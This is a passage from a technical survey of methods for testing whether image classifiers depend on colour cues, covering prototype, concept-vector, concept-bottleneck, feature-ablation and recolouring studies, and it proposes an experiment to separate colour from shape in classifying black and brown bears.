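FGVis shows colours and leaves the viewer to interpret them. Other methods put a name and a number to the cue. One of them builds on ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a photograph by comparing patches of it with prototypes, which are stored patches from the training photographs. If $d$ is the distance between a prototype and the most similar patch, as measured inside the network, the similarity is

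$$g = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The network adds up the similarities, each multiplied by a learned weight, to get a score for each class. Its explanation for a bird is then a pair of pictures, with the claim that this patch looks like that one.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, point out that such a pair is ambiguous. A prototype from a white pelican might stand for a white neck, an orange beak or a long beak. Their solution is to alter the photograph and see how far the similarity drops. They make five altered copies, each with a change to hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture. For shape they bend the image along a wave, and for texture they smooth away fine detail. They set the strengths so that each change moves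 the network's internal representation by the same amount on average. The local importance of a property $i$ for prototype $j$ in photograph $k$ is the drop in similarity, and the global importance is an average that gives more weight to photographs in which the prototype is clearly present:

$$\phi^{\text{local}}_{ijk} = g_{jk} - \hat{g}_{ijk} \qquad\qquad \phi^{\text{global}}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k \phi^{\text{local}}_{ijk}\, g_{jk}}{\sum_k g_{jk}}$$

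Suppose a prototype of a yellow breast has similarities of 4, 3 and 0.5 to three photographs, and a change of hue lowers them to 2, 2 and 0.5. The drops are 2, 1 and 0, which average 1. But the third photograph barely contains a yellow breast, so its drop of zero means little. Weighting each drop by the original similarity gives (2 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 0.5) / 7.5, or about 1.5.

Nauta and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes on photographs of 200 bird species, and it reached 78.3% accuracy. Hue had the most variable importance scores, mattering a great deal for some prototypes and little for others. In two cases, someone comparing the network's reasons with a person's by eye would have missed its use of colour or wrongly assumed it. One prototype shows a bird's webbed feet, which a person would probably take to be about their shape. Shape scored low and hue scored high, and the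 closest matches from other species were red feet. Another prototype seems to show a red eye, but hue scored low, and its matches had light and dark stripes around the eye, including on a black-eyed bird.

The scores have weaknesses. Nauta and colleagues report that the scores agree between training and test photographs, citing a t-test with p-values below $3.5^{-11}$, but p-values that small would ordinarily indicate a difference. The scores also explain only the similarity to one prototype, which is one term in the sum that decides the class. And the chosen properties are better suited to detecting reliance on yellow breasts than on black fur. Changing the hue of something black has no visible effect, and the method deliberately leaves overall brightness unchanged. Lowering the contrast would make black fur greyer, so a prototype that depended on blackness might show up under "contrast"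 and be hard to tell apart from one that depended on edges.

### Concept vectors

These scores require a network built around prototypes, which InceptionV1 isn't. Kim and colleagues developed a measurement for existing networks, called TCAV, that works with any concept a user can illustrate. The user collects photographs that show the concept, such as red objects, and a second set of random photographs. Both sets go through the network as far as a chosen layer, and a simple linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, $v$, points from "not red" towards "red". The next step is to ask what happens to a class when the activations move slightly in that direction:

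$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{h(f(x)+\epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the layer's activations on photograph $x$, and $h$ is the rest of the network, up to the logit for the class. $S(x)$ is a directional derivative. If the layer had only two activations, with a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), $S(x)$ would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards red would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. Any set of photographs yields a vector, which may be meaningless, so the method repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and rejects concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

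Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, and found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. In the experiment with captions, where they knew roughly what the network depended on, TCAV scores closely matched that dependence. Their linear classifiers could also recognise colours accurately from the activations of every layer, so the network keeps colour information throughout, whether or not it uses it.

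In a variant of the method that would suit the bears, the classifier can learn to separate two related concepts (the paper's example is brown hair and black hair), which gives a vector pointing from one to the other. If $h$ is the black-bear logit minus the brown-bear logit, its derivative along the vector from brown fur to black fur would show whether a step in that direction favours the black bear. This would give some information about the choice between the bears, which a count of busy channels does not.

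How informative the score would be depends partly on the photographs that define the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, presumably because chief executives wear suits. A vector learned from photographs of black and brown animals could likewise reflect species, habitat or lighting as well as colour. Recoloured copies of the same photographs would isolate colour better. The score also ignores the size of the derivatives, so it reaches its maximum of 1 even if every photograph has only a tiny positive derivative.

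Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) go further in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, arguing that TCAV reveals only correlations. This seems too harsh, because the derivative comes from the network's own calculation of the logit. But the derivative describes an infinitely small step, and the network could respond quite differently to losing a colour entirely.

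### Models built on named concepts

A concept bottleneck model builds human cues into the classifier. It computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns a photograph into scores for named concepts and $f$ predicts the class from those scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the idea on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labelled with features such as bill shape and wing colour. Researchers usually use 112 of these features as concepts. Many are colours, and the list in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) includes six for the wing alone. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct it and $f$ will predict the class again. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several such corrections.

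With a model like this, we can check for human cues by reading the score for "black wing" and seeing how $f$ uses it, but only if the score comes from black on the wing. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made heat maps for individual concepts and found that those for leg colour missed the leg, while those for wing pattern covered the whole bird. They conceded that heat maps might not suit this purpose. A second result doesn't depend on heat maps. The researchers trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays through a single concept and compared them with a predictor given that concept's true value. When they trained both stages together, the model did better than that predictor. For one concept, the model's typical error was 0.44, against 0.80 for the predictor. The score must have carried information about the grade that the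 concept itself doesn't contain.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, traced part of the extra information to the labels. The standard version of CUB takes a majority vote for each species and gives all its photographs the same labels, so a bird is labelled as having "grey legs" even if its legs are hidden in the grass. These labels match what the annotator recorded for the individual photograph only about 82% of the time. A model can therefore get every concept right by recognising the species and giving that species' labels. When they gave classifiers the annotators' own record for each photograph, the best one named 37.5% of the birds correctly, whereas bottleneck models regularly exceed 70%. The gap is large, though 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because a single online worker annotated each photograph and the annotations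 are noisy.

They then limited how much of the photograph each concept score could use. After training each model on concepts alone, they fitted a simple classifier to see how well its scores predicted the species. With an ordinary ResNet50, which uses most or all of the image, this classifier was right 72% of the time. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels it was right 43% of the time, with 17 by 17 pixels 32%, and with 9 by 9 pixels 16%. Small patches also made the concept scores less accurate, so not all of the drop came from removing illegitimate information.

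Restricting the patches also makes it possible to trace each score to one spot. That spot was near the right part 80% of the time for concepts about the head, but only 18% for concepts about the body, because the model mostly inferred body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is a good guide to the species. A score named "black wing" could therefore depend mostly on the face. Labels for individual photographs reduced this problem, giving 59% for the head and 46% for the body, although tails and legs still reached only 8% and 4%.

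Finally, they blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In a concept embedding model, a popular variant that stores a vector as well as a score for each concept, this lowered the scores by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the model did use the part, but its concept scores did not reflect this. The result is weaker evidence for colour concepts than for others, since a blurred yellow wing is still mostly yellow. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) had reported a similar result. According to Saralajew and colleagues' summary, masking either the relevant region or an irrelevant one changed the accuracy of the concept predictions by at most 3.5 percentage points.

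The idea may still work. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found that models can tie concepts to the right parts of an image if they have suitable training data, for instance data in which the concepts don't always occur together. For bears, that would mean labelling the coat colour in each photograph and including black bears with brown coats. If every black bear has the label "black fur", training doesn't require the model to distinguish the fur from the species.

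### Finding a colour feature and switching it off

Newer methods look for the concepts that ordinary networks have formed on their own. SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, names channels automatically. It collects the image patches that activate a channel most strongly and passes them to CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. The average of CLIP's outputs becomes the channel's position in a space that also contains phrases, so a user can type a description and get back the closest channels. SemanticLens separately estimates how much each channel contributed to a given decision, which Summit's counts don't measure.

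The user can then audit a class by listing valid and spurious concepts and checking which ones the important channels resemble. The valid concepts for the class "ox" in a ResNet50 included curved horns, but important channels also matched palm trees, carts and Indian people. Dreyer and colleagues tested the effect of these spurious concepts with artificial pictures that contained them but no ox. One alone rarely misled the network, but with all three, "ox" was among the five highest-scoring classes more than half the time. They also audited 26 other classes and found none that relied on valid concepts alone.

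An audit like this could quickly find candidates for a black-fur channel in a network of any size. But it works from patches, so it can separate a coat's colour from its texture no better than Summit's patches could. The names can also be inconsistent. The paper describes neuron 179 of one layer as responding to long-furred animals on grass in one passage and to Indian people in another, so either one description is a mistake or the neuron responds to both. The ox test also has a limit, since it adds concepts to a picture rather than removing one from inside the network.

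Stevens and colleagues did remove one, and it was a colour. They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activations of a late layer of CLIP as 24,576 features. If $a$ stands for the activations at one patch of the image, the autoencoder computes features $s$ and an approximate reconstruction $\hat{a} = Ws + b$. The experimenter changes $s$ to $s'$, rebuilds the activations and adds back the error $a - \hat{a}$, so that the details which the autoencoder missed are not lost. Written out, most of this cancels:

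$$a' = (a - \hat{a}) + Ws' + b = a + W(s' - s)$$

Switching off feature $k$ therefore subtracts only its strength times its column of $W$ from the activations. The changed activations then pass through the rest of the network to a classifier.

In an example from Stevens and colleagues, a classifier using CLIP's features calls a photograph a blue jay. Selecting the bird's wing brings up a feature whose strongest examples are all blue feathers. When they suppressed this feature, the answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a bird of similar build without the blue. If the feature had also carried the bird's shape, suppressing it should have led to a bird of some other shape. In a second experiment, on a network that labels each part of a scene, suppressing a "sand" feature changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged.

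This is the most direct evidence in this group of methods that a network relies on a colour it has encoded, but Stevens and colleagues support their claims only with qualitative examples. They don't report how many blue jays the network classifies as another species when the feature is off, or how many it would misclassify if some other feature were suppressed by the same amount. Without those two rates, it is hard to say whether the network needs blue to recognise a blue jay or whether blue merely decided the result in one photograph.

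For the bears, part of this experiment needs nothing more than arithmetic. Each channel of InceptionV1's last layer adds its own term to the difference between the two bears' logits, so switching off channel $j$, with class weights $w$ and average response $\bar{a}_j$, simply removes that term:

$$\Delta\left(z_{\text{black}} - z_{\text{brown}}\right) = -\left(w_{\text{black},j} - w_{\text{brown},j}\right)\bar{a}_j$$

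Suppose the network scores a photograph 0.6 higher for black bear than for brown bear, and the black-fur channel contributes 0.9 to that difference. Without the channel, the difference is −0.3, so brown bear scores higher. Repeating this calculation for every photograph of a black bear would give the share for which the higher score switches to brown bear, and doing the same with a face channel would give a figure for comparison. If colour is spread over several channels, they would have to be removed together. Removing channels from earlier layers would also require rerunning the rest of the network.

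## Changing the colour and measuring the effect

An experimenter can recolour a photograph, run both versions through the classifier and compare the outputs. The experimenter can also show people the same pictures. Unlike switching off a channel, this method does not require access to the network's inner workings or a good guess about which channels carry the colour. The recolouring is difficult because the common methods leave part of the colour cue in place, change something besides colour, or both.

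### What each alteration removes and leaves

Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's three values with one weighted sum. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, use

$$Y = 0.29\,r + 0.587\,g + 0.114\,b$$

and copy the result into all three channels, so that the network still receives an input of the usual form. This removes hue and vividness but keeps brightness, which is a large part of the difference between a black coat and a brown one. The table follows two invented pixels, one from each coat, through several alterations.

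| Alteration | Brown fur (red, green, blue) | Black fur (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120, 80, 50 | 30, 30, 30 |
| Greyscale | 87, 87, 87 | 30, 30, 30 |
| Channels swapped | 80, 50, 120 | 30, 30, 30 |
| Hue turned by 120° | 50, 120, 80 | 30, 30, 30 |
| Negative | 135, 175, 205 | 225, 225, 225 |

In greyscale, the brown fur is still almost three times as bright as the black. A classifier that sorts bears by how dark they are would lose very little accuracy, so a good score on greyscale bears wouldn't show that it ignores coat colour.

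*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) deals with leftover brightness by adding histogram equalisation, which spreads a picture's brightness values evenly over the available range. To check whether the treatment worked, it uses pairs of pictures that show the same object in its original colour and in a new one, and tests whether a simple classifier can recover the new colour from a network's activations after the treatment. The classifier did little better than always naming the most common colour. Any recolouring experiment could use a check like this. For bears, though, equalisation would probably not be enough, because it preserves the order of brightnesses, so fur that was the darkest thing in the picture would remain the darkest.

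Channel swapping gives the network a wrong colour instead of no colour. Singh and colleagues put the green values in the red channel, the blue values in the green channel and the red values in the blue channel. This preserves edges and fur texture. It also preserves the plain average of the three values, but not brightness as people see it, which depends mostly on green. By the greyscale formula, the brown pixel in the table drops from 87 to 66. Burgert and colleagues, who also use channel shuffling, describe it as leaving intensity unchanged, which is true only of the plain average. A swap does nothing to black fur, as with the zebras in the school bus experiment.

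Singh and colleagues also measured how strange the altered pictures are, since strangeness alone can cause errors. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of pixel values have the same distribution. For bird photographs it was 0.10 after greyscale conversion, 0.15 after the swap and 0.34 for photographic negatives. Greyscale conversion changes the distribution least, and negatives are a poor choice because they change it most.

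Hue rotation moves every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel. *The Shape of Events* (2026) measures the ImageNet accuracy of nine models at ten angles, in steps of 36 degrees, which gives a curve rather than the single point a channel swap gives. A small rotation produces colours that could occur in a real photograph, so a steep fall in accuracy at small angles is better evidence of reliance on exact colours than a fall at 180 degrees, which could be due to the strangeness of the image. Rotating by 120 or 240 degrees is the same as a swap that moves each channel one place along. Black has no hue, so this method can't alter a black bear either.

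All these methods change the whole picture. If the grass turns blue along with the bear, either change could cause a drop in accuracy. Recolouring only the animal avoids this, but the experimenter first has to find its outline. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used pictures of dog breeds and flowers to test models that answer questions about pictures in words. They shifted the hue and vividness of only the dog or flower in one set of copies, and turned only the background grey in another. These are the results for multiple-choice questions.

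| Model and photographs | Unaltered | Background grey | Object recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, dogs | 96.7% | 95.6% | 90.1% |
| InternVL3, dogs | 93.1% | 91.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, flowers | 95.7% | 94.0% | 83.1% |
| InternVL3, flowers | 88.2% | 82.4% | 74.1% |

The object's colour seems to matter more than the colour of its surroundings. But the comparison is uneven, because the object was given a misleading colour while the background only had its colour removed. Recolouring the background by the same amount would have been a fairer control. The drop for dogs may also be an underestimate, because a shift in hue and vividness hardly changes a black or white coat.

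An edit that works on bears also has to change brightness, which introduces new artefacts. A black coat in a photograph often holds little detail, and brightening it amplifies camera noise. Darkening a brown coat hides the texture of the fur. The mask may leave a rim of the old colour around the animal. A network that ignores colour but relies on texture or edges could respond to any of these changes.

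Researchers can also change an animal's colour with an image generator, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text description. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) used one in *SUB* to make photorealistic birds with a single feature changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Asking for that bird directly tends to produce an ordinary blue jay, so they generated two pictures from the same noise, one of the jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step they compared the noise the generator would remove from each picture, and averaged the two wherever they were close. They reduced this averaging as the pictures took form, then discarded the second picture.

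Many attempts still fail. The new feature doesn't appear, the wrong part changes, or nothing changes. Bader and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each of 1,485 combinations of a species and a new feature, then kept the 50 that another model scored as most likely to show the feature. After this filter and a round of human checks, 768 combinations remained, or 38,400 pictures. People then picked out the intended feature 94.0% of the time.

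Concept bottleneck models did much worse. The best detected the new feature 45.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Given the jay with the yellow crown, one reported a blue crown and every other feature of a standard blue jay. The result fits the earlier evidence that such models infer the features from the species. It doesn't show how much they rely on crown colour to name the species, because Bader and colleagues scored only the features. Measuring that would also require an unaltered version of each picture for comparison, and none exists because the generator invents the whole scene.

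Methods that edit an existing photograph allow the result to be compared with the original. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) applies generated edits to photographs of birds, wild cats and pets, and reports how much each edit changes a classifier's score. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets the user switch named concepts on and off, confines the changes to the relevant regions with a mask, and preserves the correlations between features. Preserving correlations makes the pictures look natural, but it is a drawback when testing which features a classifier relies on. If brown coats and a certain muzzle shape go together in the training photographs, the generator may change the muzzle along with the coat.

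### Relative accuracy

Suppose a network names 90 of 100 bears correctly, and 72 after recolouring. Its relative accuracy, the share of its original accuracy that it keeps, is 72/90, or 0.80. Dividing by the original accuracy puts good and mediocre classifiers on the same scale.

With few categories this figure flatters the classifier, because guessing alone earns a good score. Burgert and colleagues use a corrected version when they compare datasets:

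$$R_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

If the network chooses between only two bears, chance is 50%, and the same result becomes (72 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.55. On Yu and colleagues' true-or-false questions about dogs, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 86.2% when they recoloured the dogs. Its relative accuracy is 0.91 without the correction for chance and, if guessing would be right half the time, 0.81 with it. For a choice among a thousand classes, the correction makes almost no difference.

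### Sixteen everyday categories

Burgert and colleagues made the most careful comparison of people and networks with this measure. They chose 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, airplane and knife. Each of their 20 participants saw a fixation square for 300 milliseconds, a photograph for 200 milliseconds, and then visual noise for 200 milliseconds to limit further processing of the photograph. The participant then clicked on one of the 16 category names or "not clear".

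Each photograph had five versions: unaltered, in greyscale, smoothed to weaken texture, and cut into a 3-by-3 or a 6-by-6 grid with the pieces shuffled. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. Every hundred trials, the researchers checked participants' attention by telling them to click on a category they knew to be wrong, and discarded trials if participants failed the check.

The networks received the same pictures. For each picture, the researchers added up the scores of all the ImageNet classes in the right category and counted the answer as correct if the total passed 0.5. The table gives relative accuracies but leaves out the 6-by-6 shuffle, on which people and the standard ResNet50 differ most.

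| | Greyscale | Texture smoothed | 3-by-3 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.965 |
| CLIP | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.959 |
| EfficientNet | 0.987 | 0.892 | 0.870 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.948 | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| ResNet50, standard training | 0.924 | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.859 | 0.761 | 0.795 |

People recognised these categories just as well without colour, while the standard ResNet50 lost about 8% of its accuracy and MobileNetV3 about 14%. Burgert and colleagues identify CLIP as closest to people overall. But a network can resemble people in how much it relies on one cue and differ greatly on another. EfficientNet is marginally closer to people than CLIP is on colour, but it kept only 24% of its accuracy after the 6-by-6 shuffle, while people kept 76%.

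Some of the gap between people and ResNet50 probably comes from the design. The researchers picked most of the photographs because a ResNet50 had classified them with the greatest confidence, so altering them could only lower its scores. They did not pick photographs to suit the participants. The 0.5 threshold also penalises a network when the correct category scores highest but falls below 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues took the highest-scoring category instead, the greyscale figure for ResNet50 rose from 0.924 to 0.944. People have also seen plenty of black-and-white photographs, unlike a network trained only on colour pictures.

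The broad categories are a larger limit for the bear question. The scoring groups all dog breeds together, so a network that confuses two breeds once the colour is removed loses no accuracy. People can tell a dog from a knife without colour, but they may still need it to tell two similar animals apart.

Burgert and colleagues also tested a ResNet50 on all thousand ImageNet classes, where confusing two breeds counts as an error. In 94.2% of the classes, the 6-by-6 shuffle reduced performance more than greyscale did. The classes they name as unusually dependent on colour include coffeepots, ladles and sunglasses. None of these has a fixed colour, so a large drop in performance on greyscale images doesn't always mean that the classifier identifies the object by its own colour.

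### When two cues conflict

Another way to compare cues is to make them conflict. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another. In its leading example, a cat with the skin of an elephant, a ResNet50 gave "Indian elephant" the highest score, 63.9%. Across the experiment, networks tended to classify by texture, while people tended to classify by shape. A black bear with a brown coat is a natural example of such a conflict, because its colour suggests a brown bear and its build suggests a black bear.

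Burgert and colleagues object that a conflict shows which cue wins, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. A network might follow the more conspicuous of two cues when they clash and still do well on normal photographs without it. They also find three faults in the pictures and the procedure:

- The borrowed surface brings colours and pieces of outline with it, so "texture" answers may not be due to texture.
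- The surface covers the background as well as the object, which gives it more of the picture than the shape has.
- Participants answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim et al., 2026) also reports that people could identify the shape in these pictures 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time. A preference for shape is weaker evidence when the texture is often unrecognisable. In a redesigned set of pictures, people could identify the shape 99% of the time and the texture 87% of the time.

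These objections matter for the bears too. Photographs of brown-coated black bears would show whether a network gives more weight to colour or build, and a network that called them all brown bears would be relying more on colour. But the result would depend on how visible the bear's build was, since a photograph of a bear curled up asleep shows its colour but little of its shape.

### Allowing for the damage an alteration does

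Removing a cue has a problem of its own, the one Jiang and colleagues raised: a large drop in accuracy can mean heavy reliance on the cue or merely a destructive alteration. Their remedy is to measure the destruction separately. They describe each picture by a fixed set of handcrafted measurements, which don't come from any of the networks under test, and then calculate how well the categories separate:

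$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W} \qquad\qquad \text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

$S_B$ is the spread of the category averages around the overall average, and $S_W$ is the spread of the pictures around their own category's average. If $J$ falls from 3.0 to 2.4, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0.2. A fair comparison of two cues uses alterations with the same SDI.

Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to weaken texture and warped them to weaken shape, each at many strengths. At equal SDI, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, whereas Burgert and colleagues had concluded the reverse.

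The calibration may not be the only reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced patch shuffling with warping. In a preliminary test at one fixed strength of each alteration, with no matching by SDI, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. EfficientNet lost more from warping, keeping 72.7% of its accuracy when warped and 75.5% when blurred. The choice of alteration seems to matter as much as the calibration.

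The matched comparison left out colour because greyscale conversion can't be varied in strength. In the preliminary test, greyscale reduced every network's accuracy less than the other changes did. The convolutional networks kept 91.5% of their accuracy on average, and InceptionV3, a later relative of the network in the bear study, kept 90.4%. The test again used 16 broad categories. The drop may have been small because colour doesn't help much in telling such categories apart, and the networks might still rely on it heavily where it helps more.

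### Similar species

Singh and colleagues show how much the effect of changing colour depends on the categories being classified. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on colour photographs from one dataset at a time, then tested it on unaltered, greyscale and channel-swapped pictures. Relative accuracies are in brackets.

| Photographs | Categories | In colour | Greyscale | Channels swapped |
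|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday categories (STL-10) | 10 | 88.1% | 80.6% (0.91) | 73.5% (0.83) |
| Cat and dog breeds | 37 | 88.5% | 72.1% (0.81) | 61.6% (0.70) |
| Flowers | 102 | 97.4% | 64.8% (0.67) | 56.3% (0.58) |
| Bird species (CUB) | 200 | 77.4% | 31.0% (0.40) | 17.6% (0.23) |

On everyday categories the network kept nine tenths of its accuracy in greyscale, but on birds it kept only four tenths. A bird network trained from scratch kept only about a fifth, falling from 61.4% to 12.4%. Several other architectures showed a similar pattern, so Singh and colleagues attribute the dependence on colour mainly to the task. Bird experts use colour too, so this dependence doesn't make the networks unlike people.

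The categories become both more numerous and more similar further down the table, and Singh and colleagues leave open how much each change contributes. With 200 species to choose from, a small loss of information is more likely to make the network rank a different species first. Testing a bird network on pairs of similar species would help separate the two explanations.

They also tried to reduce the dependence on colour through training. They trained one version of the bird network first on pictures with randomly swapped channels and jittered colours, then on normal ones. It scored 71.5% on normal birds and 69.9% on channel-swapped birds, but only 45.4% in greyscale. The network had learned to handle the kind of swaps used in its training, but it still relied on colour. Modern training often includes random colour changes, so an experimenter should know which ones were used to train a network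 before choosing an alteration to test it with.

Some of the drop on greyscale birds may still come from the network's unfamiliarity with greyscale images of birds. Training a new network on greyscale birds would remove that problem and show how well the birds in the photographs can be told apart without colour. But it wouldn't show how much the original network relies on colour, because the new network could learn to use cues that the original ignores.

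### What the pictures offer

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, carried out an experiment of this second kind for three cues. They cut the object out of its background and made three reduced pictures from it:

- For shape, an estimate of how far each part of the object is from the camera, with no colour or surface pattern.
- For texture, four square patches from a greyscale copy, placed side by side so that the outline disappears.
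- For colour, a scrambled picture. A Fourier transform breaks the image into waves, a random shift moves each wave, and the reverse transform produces coloured clouds with roughly the original mix of colours.

A separate ResNet-18 learned to classify each kind of picture. A small further network then combined the three. To divide the credit, Ge and colleagues multiplied each network's features $V$ by the slope of the class probability $p^k$ with respect to those features:

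$$S^k = \max\left(0,\ \sum \frac{\partial p^k}{\partial V}\,V\right)$$

They calculated this for shape, texture and colour, and averaged the shares over a class or a whole dataset. On the CUB birds, colour had the largest share, which they find reasonable because all the species are bird-shaped and feathered. The shares varied widely between species. Colour had a 99.2% share for the Kentucky warbler, texture 72.7% for the American pipit, and shape 44.8% for Bewick's wren.

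This measures how useful each cue is to a network trained on that cue alone. It doesn't show that ordinary bird classifiers go by colour, because they see all the cues at once and may use any combination that works. Ge and colleagues also assembled 17 ImageNet classes that they expected colour to dominate. The colour network reached 82% on these classes, but the texture network reached 73% and the shape network 70%. On another set, chosen for shape, the combined network scored 95% with all three cues and 86% without shape. A classifier could therefore do well on either set without relying much on the cue expected to dominate.

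For the two bears, this method would answer the question of whether colour is diagnostic in the photographs. It would say nothing about InceptionV1.

Ge and colleagues showed the same reduced pictures to 109 people, in 3,270 trials, with two ordinary photographs of each class on screen for reference. On the 17 colour-dominated classes, people were right 46.5% of the time from colour alone, 32.3% from shape and 19.7% from texture. Guessing would give about 6%. On the classes chosen for shape or for texture, people also did best with that cue. Ge and colleagues conclude that their system and people rely mainly on the same features for the same classes.

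People and the networks agree on the best cue for the colour-dominated classes, but not on the second-best. People did better with shape than with texture, while the networks did slightly better with texture. The gap between 46.5% and 82% is harder to interpret, because the colour network had trained on hundreds of scrambled pictures per class, whereas people were trying to match a coloured cloud to two photographs. People's score shows what they can work out from colour alone, and they may use colour quite differently when looking at a whole animal.

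### A full test for two bears

The published recolouring tests on dogs and birds suggest how to test the bear claim directly. The quantity to measure is again the black-bear logit minus the brown-bear logit. This margin, $m(x)$, is positive when the network favours black bear. The first step is to recolour the coat in each photograph to a typical colour of the other species, changing its brightness as well as its hue, and to record how far the margin moves:

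$$E_{\text{colour}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \left[m(x_{\text{recoloured}}) - m(x)\right]$$

The change in margin should be averaged separately for black bears and brown bears, because the margin is expected to move in opposite directions for the two species. A control edit uses the same mask and software but gives the animal another shade within its own species' usual range. If the control edit moves the margin nearly as much, the network is probably responding to the editing.

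The second step measures the effect of shape in the same way. The experimenter warps the outline of the shoulders and face towards the other species and leaves the coat unchanged, which gives $E_{\text{shape}}$. Changes of colour and outline have no common unit, but a sensible substitute is to take each cue all the way to the other species' typical value. This measures how much of the difference between the two species, as the network scores it, each cue accounts for.

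The third step needs no editing. It uses a crossed test set, in which colour and species vary independently: black bears with black coats, black bears with brown coats, brown bears with brown coats, and brown bears with very dark coats. To see what the results could look like, suppose the margin is a simple sum,

$$m = a\,c + b\,s$$

where $c$ is +1 for a dark coat and −1 for a brown one, and $s$ is +1 for a black bear's build and −1 for a brown bear's. The numbers below are invented. The first network uses only colour ($a = 2$, $b = 0$), the second only shape ($a = 0$, $b = 2$), and the third both ($a = 1.2$, $b = 0.8$).

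| Illustrative margins | Colour only | Shape only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black bear, black coat | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Black bear, brown coat | −2.0 | +2.0 | −0.4 |
| Brown bear, brown coat | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Brown bear, very dark coat | +2.0 | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| Change when a typical black bear is recoloured brown | −4.0 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Change when a typical black bear is reshaped | 0 | −4.0 | −1.6 |

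On typical bears the three networks give identical margins, so no test on typical photographs could tell them apart. The crossed groups separate them. With $m_1$ to $m_4$ standing for the average margins in the first four rows, the two weights are

$$a = \frac{(m_1 - m_2) + (m_4 - m_3)}{4} \qquad\qquad b = \frac{(m_1 + m_2) - (m_3 + m_4)}{4}$$

For the third network, $a$ is (2.4 + 2.4)/4, or 1.2, and $b$ is (1.6 + 1.6)/4, or 0.8.

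Accuracy alone would miss much of this. The third network gets both crossed groups wrong, just as the colour-only network does, although it gives shape two fifths of the weight. If its weights were swapped, to 0.8 for colour and 1.2 for shape, it would classify all four groups correctly. Its relative accuracy after recolouring would be 1, even though recolouring a black bear would lower the margin by 1.6. Relative accuracy changes only when an alteration changes how a photograph is classified, so a study of two similar species should report the margins too.

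Real networks won't follow a simple sum. For example, colour might matter a lot when the bear is far away and little when its face is visible. A first check is to compare $m_1 - m_2$ with $m_4 - m_3$, which should be equal if colour has the same effect in both species. Another is to sort the photographs by distance and pose.

Labels for the crossed set should come from specialists or from animals of known identity, because the voters who labelled ImageNet may have sorted bears by colour. Brown-coated black bears may live in different habitats from black-coated ones, so the backgrounds need matching. The network has a thousand classes, so it might classify a recoloured bear as a dog. The margin between the two bear classes would not reveal this, so the experimenter should also record the network's top-ranked class.

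Editing a photograph keeps the pose and background fixed but introduces artefacts. The crossed set uses real bears of unusual colour, which avoids these artefacts, but the bears may differ from other bears in more than coat colour. If both methods give similar values for $a$, neither weakness is likely to explain the result. If recolouring changes the margin but real brown-coated black bears score like other black bears, the first explanation to check is that the edits themselves caused the change.

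## Finding out which cues people use

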